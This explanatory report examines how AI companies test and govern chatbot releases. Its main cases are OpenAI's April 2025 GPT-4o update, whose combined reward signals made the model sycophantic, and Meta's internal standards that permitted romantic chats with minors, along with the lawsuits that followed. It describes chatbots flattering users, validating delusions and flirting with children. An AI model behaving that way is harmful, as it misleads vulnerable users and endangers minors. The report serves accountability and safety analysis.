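*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. In the older studies, one enthusiastic employee often improvised the fairness testing. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular tests, compulsory checklists and oversight boards, and at some companies good documentation counts toward an employee's performance targets. Some teams now look for bias while they are still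 deciding what to build, which Passi and Barocas hadn't found at CarCorp. For one study, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. These must include at least 30 of the 70 papers from 2024 and 2025, because only 91 papers appeared before 2024. Recent studies still describe staff who have time only for superficial tests because the product team sets the schedule. However, most of these studies relied on interviews, and researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while they do their work.

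Late testing also appears in newer research on generative AI. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming, another name for adversarial testing. Eleven said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before public release. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. Another paused the sensors of an AI weather forecasting system during a test, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders couldn't repair the flaw because it lay in the basic design, which is the most expensive thing to change at that stage.

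Participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had less than a year's experience, and five were university researchers, so they may not be typical of testers at large developers. One described a virtual try-on app that at first fell short of the standards it had to meet for release on Apple's App Store, which put the team under considerable pressure. By contrast, an engineer at an online shopping company didn't expect regulators to single it out, and said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry.

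Commercial pressure may not be the whole explanation. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support between October 2025 and February 2026 about AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees were often strongly committed to the cause, but they still narrowed, postponed or dropped some ethical concerns, partly because their professions had taught them to notice different problems. More time before a launch would therefore help staff only with problems that somebody had recognized.

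Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older kinds of AI. The reviewers call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce a different relationship between safety staff and product teams. These developers' frontier safety frameworks provide some evidence. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, what safeguards those capabilities trigger and who decides on release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, under which an internal safety advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their designee then decides whether to release the model and may accept any remaining risk. The evaluation gave OpenAI 75 percent for its procedure for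 such decisions and zero for a management-level risk committee, because the framework doesn't mention one.

The staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had mostly learned from experience that they could measure and advise while someone else decided. OpenAI's framework makes that division official for the most severe risks. It guarantees the advisory group a hearing and identifies who is responsible for the decision, which is more than Sam or Dave had. But if the group recommends a delay, the chief executive or the delegate must still agree before the release date moves.

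## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: which tests could stop a launch

The framework that gives OpenAI's chief executive the final decision covers severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT over a more everyday problem, the chatbot's flattery of users. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who is about to quit a job in a rage, or who believes the neighbors are spying on them, may be worse off if a chatbot agrees with them.

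The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. There are two detailed accounts of its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is a post-mortem that the company published on May 2, a week after the release. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation from that November, for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The accounts agree on most of the facts, including that OpenAI released the update after some of its own testers had expressed doubts.

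### Several good changes and one bad result

For each update of this kind, OpenAI's engineers test many small training changes separately, combine them, and evaluate the combined model. The April version included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's replies. The signal was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". As with the scores learned from human raters, the behaviors that training makes more common depend on how much weight each signal has.

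OpenAI hasn't published its scores or weights, but an invented example shows how good changes can add up to a bad one. A user describes a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks what the chatbot thinks. A candid reply points out that they could lose everything, and a flattering one calls the plan bold. The primary signal gives the candid reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. A second new signal rewards replies that draw on what the chatbot remembers about the user, and gives them 0.5 and 0.8, because the flattering reply mentions the user's love of cooking. The training software adds these up:

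total score = (weight × primary) + (weight × thumbs) + (weight × memory)

where the three weights sum to 1.

| Training setup | Weights (primary, thumbs, memory) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Memory signal only | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Both new signals | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

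The candid reply starts with a lead of 0.40 over the flattering one. The thumbs signal reduces that lead by 0.27 and the memory signal by 0.21, so an engineer who tests either one alone will still see the candid reply ahead. Together they reduce it by 0.48, and training begins to favor flattery. The primary signal's scores are the same as before; only its share of the total has changed. If the engineers had given the new signals weights of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the candid reply would have stayed ahead, by 0.72 to 0.64. The choice between 0.2 and 0.3 in a training file is therefore a safety-relevant decision, though few reviewers would think to ask about it.

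It isn't certain how much of the failure came from the thumbs signal. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams reached much the same diagnosis. In the post-mortem, OpenAI said only that each change may have contributed. The system prompt may also have been a cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update first launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". The post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair.

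### What each test could do

In its post-mortem, OpenAI described its safety evaluations at the time as blocking, meaning they could stop a launch, and its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception as mostly a way to track progress. It didn't label the other tests, so this report classifies them by how the company used them.

| Test | What it covered | Blocking or tracking | Result for the April update |
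| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Blocking | High scores |
| Frontier risk tests and red teaming | Severe harms such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and new ways to misuse a product | Grouped with the safety evaluations, but only for frontier models or risky new products | None reported |
| Hallucination and deception tests | Invented facts and misleading answers | Mainly tracking | None reported |
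| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of questions | Tracking, though weaker candidates dropped out | Generally good |
| Hands-on checks by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Tracking | Some testers thought it seemed off |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up rates, preferences between replies, and usage | Tracking, though it proved decisive | Users liked the new version |
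| Sycophancy test | | None existed | |

The tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether a model would give dangerous help to users with bad intentions. A sycophantic model harms users who have no bad intentions and are often pleased with its answers. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but a model can handle those well and still praise a ruinous business plan.

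OpenAI omitted a test for sycophancy even though its Model Spec already discouraged it. Some of its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects a user's attitudes back at them, but the company hadn't made that work part of its launch process. A test was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The gap between the written rule and the daily work resembles the one Meyer and Rowan describe, but it seems to have come from unfinished work rather than a wish to keep up appearances.

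### HH wins its A/B test

The engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that employees called HH clearly won the A/B test that followed. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, had begun tracking such figures in early 2023, when some colleagues still wondered why usage mattered.

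In one more check, which the company calls a "vibe check", Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, spent time talking to HH. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH seemed off to them. OpenAI went ahead on the basis of good numbers despite what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". Neither account names the person who made the final decision.

The A/B test wasn't an independent check on the new reward signal, although it seemed to confirm the offline results. Training had rewarded HH for replies that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test counted thumbs-up clicks, among other signs of approval. If users like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both the training reward and the A/B test. Passi and Barocas described the same weakness in tests that take their labels from the same source as the training data.

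An A/B test also reports averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 percent of its users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 10,000 people had received HH in the test, about seven of them would have been in that group. Even if HH had made all seven worse, the average would barely have changed, and some of the seven might have counted in its favor by coming back every day.

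There was still a case for releasing HH. Hands-on testing depends on taste, and the Model Behavior team could have been reacting to an unfamiliar style. A company that stopped every update a tester disliked would release very little. To judge how seriously to take the warning, OpenAI's managers needed to know how often the team had given similar warnings about earlier updates that turned out fine, and neither account gives that figure. But the A/B test was less relevant than the testers' warning, because it could show whether people enjoyed the replies, which nobody disputed, while the testers were worried about whether the replies were good for them.

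### From release to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote on X that GPT-4o had improved in "both intelligence and personality".

Complaints started almost immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the early usage and feedback for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began returning all users to an earlier version, and the rollback took about a day.

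OpenAI's correction was fast compared with the other cases here. Some staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had argued that companies learn more from a release than from caution beforehand, and OpenAI did learn quickly. But this sycophancy was conspicuous, and people could post screenshots of it. Users might not have noticed a milder version.

The rollback restored an earlier model that was also sycophantic, but less so. That model, known inside OpenAI as GG, dated from late March, and Altman wrote after the withdrawal that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. So the company weighed usefulness against flattery a second time that weekend, and this decision drew much less attention. GPT-4o remained the default model until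 GPT-5 replaced it in August.

The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The April update was available for less than a week, so it can't account for most of these cases, and some of the conversations began before its release. The cases are better evidence about GPT-4o over several months than about the update.

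### How clear the warning was

OpenAI and the Times disagree most about what the testers said. OpenAI says testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The Times reports that the Model Behavior team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

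Both accounts could be literally true. People can discuss a problem on Slack without recording it as a test result, and OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. A tester who finds the praise excessive is also, in a sense, complaining about tone. The article describes the channel before it describes the release, but doesn't date the channel or quote any messages from it.

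OpenAI described the warning within days, when memories were fresh, but a vague warning made the company look less careless. The employees spoke months later, when the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and hindsight could have made their doubts seem clearer than they were. But three people mentioned a Slack channel on a named topic, which is harder to misremember than a feeling. It seems more likely than not that some testers had identified the problem before the release, even if nobody had put it into a formal report.

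The disagreement matters because each view implies a different remedy. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly lacked a test that could quantify it. If they had named the problem, OpenAI already had the information, but the testers lacked the authority to make it affect the launch decision. The developer Simon Willison took the second view on the day the post-mortem appeared. He wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) that the "biggest miss" was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the hands-on checks.

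### What OpenAI promised

In its post-mortem, OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call". It promised to build tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publicly explain even small updates. The most important promise was to let behavior problems block a launch, including problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. OpenAI committed to stopping a release on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

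That rule would have reversed the April decision, but it is hard to apply because testers' impressions have no pass mark. Someone has to decide how many uneasy testers are enough to stop a launch, and OpenAI didn't say who in its post-mortem.

OpenAI has clearly kept the measurement part of its promise. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 (lower is better). This time OpenAI also counted sycophantic replies in early A/B tests, and found 69 percent fewer among free users and 75 percent fewer among paying users. The card doesn't give a score that would have stopped the release.

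GPT-5's launch tests didn't cover two related risks, emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its evaluations in this area were still maturing. In results it published in October, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in only 50 percent of difficult conversations about emotional reliance and 27 percent of those about mental health. An updated version scored 97 and 92 percent. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because models tended to fail them, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. They do show that a company can fix a problem after it is exposed and still miss a related one. OpenAI then added both subjects to its standard tests for future releases.

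### Whether the new tests block anything

OpenAI later released two models that did worse on the new tests than their predecessors. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported in November that both models did slightly worse on emotional reliance, and that the Instant model also did worse on mental health. OpenAI said it would keep investigating.

This decision may have been sensible. The Instant model still did better than the August version on both subjects, and early A/B measurements suggested that the Thinking model had improved on emotional reliance. A blocking test can allow a decline as long as the score stays above some minimum. But OpenAI didn't publish a minimum for these tests, so readers can't tell whether the models passed a blocking test or the company only recorded the results.

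With GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, as with HH, results from real users outweighed a warning from another source. VentureBeat reported that the model's system card showed declines on self-harm and sexual content. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during online testing, and that it would monitor the model after launch and look into why the two kinds of test gave different results. But this time OpenAI checked whether the replies were harmful, whereas the April 2025 A/B test measured whether users liked them. OpenAI had also added simulated multi-turn conversations, on which the new model scored 0.992 out of 1 for emotional reliance, up from 0.952 for the previous version.

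A blocking test is useful only if its result predicts what users will get. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), compares the results of OpenAI's usual tests for launch decisions with what happened after release across several versions of GPT-5 Thinking. Those tests include conversations selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. The tests predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as good as a coin flip. Three of the six misses came from a test for extremist content on which every version had a perfect score, so it couldn't register any change.

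The researchers instead replay real conversations. They take a recent exchange, remove the old model's reply, have the new model write another, and use a third model to grade it. This predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. If OpenAI had done this with HH, it would have seen how the model would answer ordinary users before releasing it to any of them. But someone would still have needed to look for sycophancy, which isn't among the 20 kinds of misbehavior that the study tracked.

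The closest category to sycophancy is emotional reliance. The replay wrongly forecast that problematic replies in this category would fall from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 10.6 with GPT-5.4, but they rose to 32.1. Even if OpenAI had treated emotional reliance as a strict launch-blocking category, this forecast would have given it no reason to stop the release.

Direct evidence that the promise has stopped a launch is hard to find, partly because a version that fails is usually dropped without a system card. The one public example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 after it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

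### The same pressure afterward

The commercial goal that favored HH remained. In October 2025, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT less validating, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message, which four employees described to the Times, linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A team with that goal has a reason to prefer the warmer of two candidate models, whatever the launch rules require.

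A smaller episode shows how such goals can affect safety work without anyone refusing it. OpenAI and researchers at MIT had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study couldn't establish that heavy use was the cause, but OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea lapsed until reports of severe harm revived it months later. Break reminders reduce the time people spend in the product, so the idea was likely to need a backer outside the safety team.

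### What the lawsuits allege

Several US states have since made sycophancy a legal issue. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint also covers GPT-4o's original launch, almost a year before the April update. It alleges that OpenAI evaluated the model for one week instead of the months it needed, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. If this is true, a release date had already limited what the tests could find.

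In October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegation that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that it has built protections that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. The states' allegations go further than the post-mortem and the Times account of the April update, which both describe a company that rewarded approval and underestimated the result, not one that set out to exploit people.

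The legal process may produce better evidence than the complaints. State attorneys general have asked OpenAI for documents on sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. If the Slack channel's messages become public, they will show what the testers wrote before April 25 and whether the people who approved the release had read it.

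## Meta's chatbot rules for minors: reviewers approve and the chief executive decides

Reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, approved a written rule that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. They could read what they were approving, whereas the people who approved OpenAI's April update had no sycophancy score to act on because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

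The rule was part of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that the news agency Reuters described in August 2025. According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News, the standards defined which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. They covered Meta AI (the company's general assistant) and the chatbots on its apps. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It would be hard to argue that Meta had skipped review, although these staff approved a standard rather than a particular release.

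### Sample requests and permitted answers

The standards combined general rules with sample requests, and marked possible answers as acceptable or unacceptable. If a user asked for a picture of someone hurting an old man, the chatbot could show punches and kicks but not death or gore. If a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, it could instead show her holding an enormous fish. It could write something false about a living person if it added that the statement was untrue.

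Examples like these clarify cases that a general rule leaves open. A contractor told only to avoid extreme violence would have to guess whether a punch counts. As with the labeling instructions in Sofia, the contractor's job is to apply the client's categories without questioning them.

The passages on minors, which had the same format, allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to compliment a child's looks. They did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that they also did not allow it to describe sexual acts to a child during roleplay.

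Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the passages on minors "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualizes children, but conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to share the revised document. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports a slightly different explanation from a Meta representative, that the passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy.

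### How an example becomes policy

Every example in a rulebook is hypothetical, so calling these passages hypothetical doesn't show that they had no effect. Suppose a company's general policy says that chatbots must not sexualize minors. A contractor is checking a reply that is romantic but not sexual, written to a user who has said they are 15. The general policy doesn't clearly cover it, so the contractor finds a similar example marked acceptable and passes the reply. Other contractors do the same with thousands of replies, and a reward model trained on their judgments learns to score romantic replies to 15-year-olds as harmless. In practice, the example has replaced the general policy, even though nobody defied the policy or decided to change it.

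Meta hasn't published how closely its training followed the standards, so this explanation rests on how such a document would be expected to work, and the chatbots' behavior could have had other causes. Stone's account is compatible with the explanation, though. If Meta had a strict general policy and a lax working document, the contractors were using the lax one. Sociologists would call this a decoupling of policy from practice, although the gap here was between two documents, and reviewers had approved the lax one.

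The word "acceptable" may also have made approval easier. Under the standards, permitted answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a reviewer who accepted an entry was only agreeing not to forbid it. Social media companies constantly make this kind of judgment about their users' posts. But Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' speech rules at Stanford, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it. A chatbot company that permits a kind of reply will itself produce such replies, perhaps often.

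It isn't known how the passages got past the reviewers. Few of them may have read that far. If each of 200 pages contains five examples, a reviewer who spends a full eight-hour day has about 29 seconds per example. A lawyer might read mainly for legal risk and an engineer for whether the rules are workable, and each could assume that somebody else had checked the pages on children. Alternatively, someone may have added the examples after the approval. In a September letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, US senator Edward Markey (2025) asked how examples entered the document and who approved them.

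The reviewers may also have read the passages and accepted them. The rules drew one line at age 13 and another between romance and sexual acts, so whoever wrote them had thought about what a chatbot should be allowed to tell a child. This makes a simple slip by the writer less likely, but it doesn't show whether the chief ethicist ever saw the page.

Markey also asked whether Meta's red teams used the standards. If they did, a tester who posed as a 14-year-old and got a chatbot to flirt might have recorded a pass, because the tester would have judged the chatbot by the same mistaken standards used to train it.

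Because the rule was written down, Reuters could eventually quote it, a senator could ask about it, and Meta could delete it. Decisions that nobody put into a rulebook took longer to become public. Willison (2025), the developer who also criticized OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o warning, called documents like this some of the best available descriptions of how chatbots are expected to behave, and wished that AI companies would publish more of them.

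### The messages from early 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. The state obtained employees' emails and messages through the lawsuit, and some became public in a filing on January 26, 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes what these documents show about Meta's AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. Meta released them in early 2024.

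In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults have romantic companions with under-18 personas. Sinha didn't believe that creating and marketing it was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such companions because they sexualized minors.

In a February message, an employee not named in the filing wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that he thought adults shouldn't be able to use underage characters for romance. Zuckerberg apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis about the underage characters.

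According to the summary of a February 20 meeting, the chief executive differed from the staff in wanting Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship". He also wanted adults to be able to have racier conversations about subjects such as sex.

In March, two employees wrote in messages that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

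The filing also includes an email from Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025. Reuters gives no date for it. Clegg thought the company's approach to sexualized companions was unwise and worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used them. He asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for this, and he expected a public backlash.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage chatbots for romance.

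Meta has a point about the February message, and the evidence on parental controls is also indirect. Reuters notes that the documents cited in the filing include nothing written by Zuckerberg. "Mark decision" is one employee's report of what managers said he had decided. He could have rejected a particular design, or asked for a delay, without opposing parental controls in principle. But the employees were writing to each other at the time and had no obvious reason to invent a refusal. The messages are good evidence that staff believed the chief executive had settled the matter, but weaker evidence of what he decided and why.

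Even the restriction that everyone seemed to agree on didn't hold. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualized underage characters and that users of all ages could engage in sexual roleplay. It also reported that Zuckerberg had wanted looser safeguards. Meta denied having overlooked protections for children and teenagers. Executives may oppose a harmful feature, but it stays in the product unless someone turns their opposition into rules, tests and code.

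### How a preference ends an argument

Suppose a safety employee proposes a switch that lets parents turn a chatbot off, and supports it with complaints and survey results. The manager of the chatbot team can reply that the chief executive has already decided, which is quicker than disputing the evidence. The evidence is still good, but no one in the conversation can act on it. The employee must either drop the proposal or ask the chief executive to reverse the decision, probably through the manager who opposes the switch.

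The manager's reply has the same effect whether or not it is accurate. Zuckerberg may have studied the complaints and rejected the switch, or he may have once remarked that he disliked controls. An employee several levels down can't easily find out which, and checking could look like an accusation. Reuters' account doesn't include a document showing the case for parental controls that Zuckerberg heard, so it is also unclear whether he rejected the safety staff's reasons or never received them.

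When a chief executive states a general preference, such as "less restrictive than proposed", staff can apply it to later proposals as well as the current one, and to many small choices he will never hear about. After a few refusals, they may stop proposing anything they expect him to dislike, and no record of those unmade proposals would turn up in a lawsuit.

Such a preference could also have influenced the content standards. In the February message, Zuckerberg wanted to stop explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, which left open whether a chatbot could have romantic conversations with them that weren't explicit. The standards allowed roughly that kind of conversation. This may be a coincidence, since Reuters didn't date the passages or identify their author, and no published message links them to Zuckerberg.

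Seniority didn't help the people who objected, even though Sinha and Davis ran the relevant safety work for the whole company and Clegg was one of its most senior executives. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, responsible AI staff had sometimes prevailed when an executive or a lawyer backed them. But at Meta, the chief executive reportedly wanted fewer restrictions, and lawyers were among those who had approved the standards.

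There is a reasonable case for letting a chief executive make this kind of decision. Safety staff may underestimate how much restrictions burden users, and adults have a legitimate interest in discussing sex without a company's supervision. Somebody has to weigh these things, and a chief executive can at least be held responsible for the result. Holding the executive responsible requires a record of the decision and the advice behind it, but the Meta messages show only that employees understood the answer to be no.

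### Parental controls and the pause

Meta announced parental controls on October 17, 2025, about 19 months after the employees' exchange. The head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to block their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with their own personalities. This control was narrower than the switch the employees said they had wanted, because the general assistant would stay on.

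On January 23, 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version with the promised controls. The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birthday and users Meta's software suspected were teenagers. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, noted that Meta had disclosed the pause quietly, in an update to the October post, days before the New Mexico trial. The filing with the employees' messages became public three days later. The timing suggests that the lawsuit had some influence on the decision, although the only reason Meta gave was the new version.

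Senator Markey asked Zuckerberg in September 2023 to keep minors away from the chatbots altogether, warning that Meta was releasing them too early. Meta's own safety staff later raised much the same objection, but the company acted only after press reports and with a trial approaching.

### What the jury and the judge decided

On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total was $375 million. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) explains in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* that this part of the trial concerned whether Meta had misled people about its platforms and their risks. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used a platform because Meta hadn't properly informed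 them of the risks, or would not have used it if Meta had.

The court reports no separate jury finding on chatbots, so the verdict doesn't establish that the companions harmed anyone, that the reviewers were negligent or that Zuckerberg overruled his safety staff.

After a second phase of the trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. His ruling also dealt with chatbots. An expert had testified about how adults and adolescents could draw them into sexualized conversations. Biedscheid remarked that Meta had spent considerable time showing how often adolescents got around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" when people misused its chatbots. He found that such misuse was to be expected. His point also weakens the case for allowing adults racier conversations,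 since limiting them to adults protects teenagers only if the company can tell which users are teenagers.

The judge ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also prevent adults from using a chatbot to simulate such an interaction with a minor, which is close to what Sinha and Davis had argued for in January 2024. The judgment doesn't mention the content standards or Zuckerberg, so it doesn't address how Meta came to allow these interactions.

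*Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the state also asked for a monitor, paid for by Meta, who could investigate the company's internal systems and receive confidential reports from employees. The two employees who were discussing parental controls might have reported to such a monitor. The judge refused because the state had been vague about what the monitor would check, and because the monitor would have been able to choose the standards as well as measure compliance. Instead, Meta must file a report every six months for five years, and the state can return to court if Meta fails to comply.

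The order covers only New Mexico. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures and planned to appeal.

A much larger settlement that month left out romantic chatbots. Meta agreed to pay a coalition of 51 attorneys general up to $18 billion over ten years and to accept an independent auditor for five, according to Gioino (2026) in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. A federal judge approved the agreement on August 26, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Torrez, who wasn't part of the coalition, regretted that the agreement didn't directly ban romantic chatbot conversations with minors. The omission is less surprising given that the lawsuit, as the California Attorney General's office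 described it, was about harmful features of Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use.

State attorneys general may turn to chatbots next. Torrez was already drafting a state law on them, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called them "a comparable concern" on the day of the Meta settlement (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

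Meta has continued to add the kind of control that Zuckerberg reportedly rejected. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company brought parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app in October 2026. Parents can see which topics their children have asked about but can't read the conversations, so a parent might learn that a child had asked about relationships but not how the chatbot replied.

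## GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo: deciding whether a review applies

Meta's reviewers approved a document that contained the rule about children, but a model can also reach users without review if somebody decides that the review doesn't apply. Two disputes at OpenAI concerned such decisions. Press accounts often confuse them because both involve versions of GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board, a committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its partner and investor.

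### The joint safety board

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board to the UK government in October 2023, before the government's AI safety summit. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. They had agreed on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment" in another product. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of its own products, so GPT-4 in Bing, its search engine, should have gone through both reviews.

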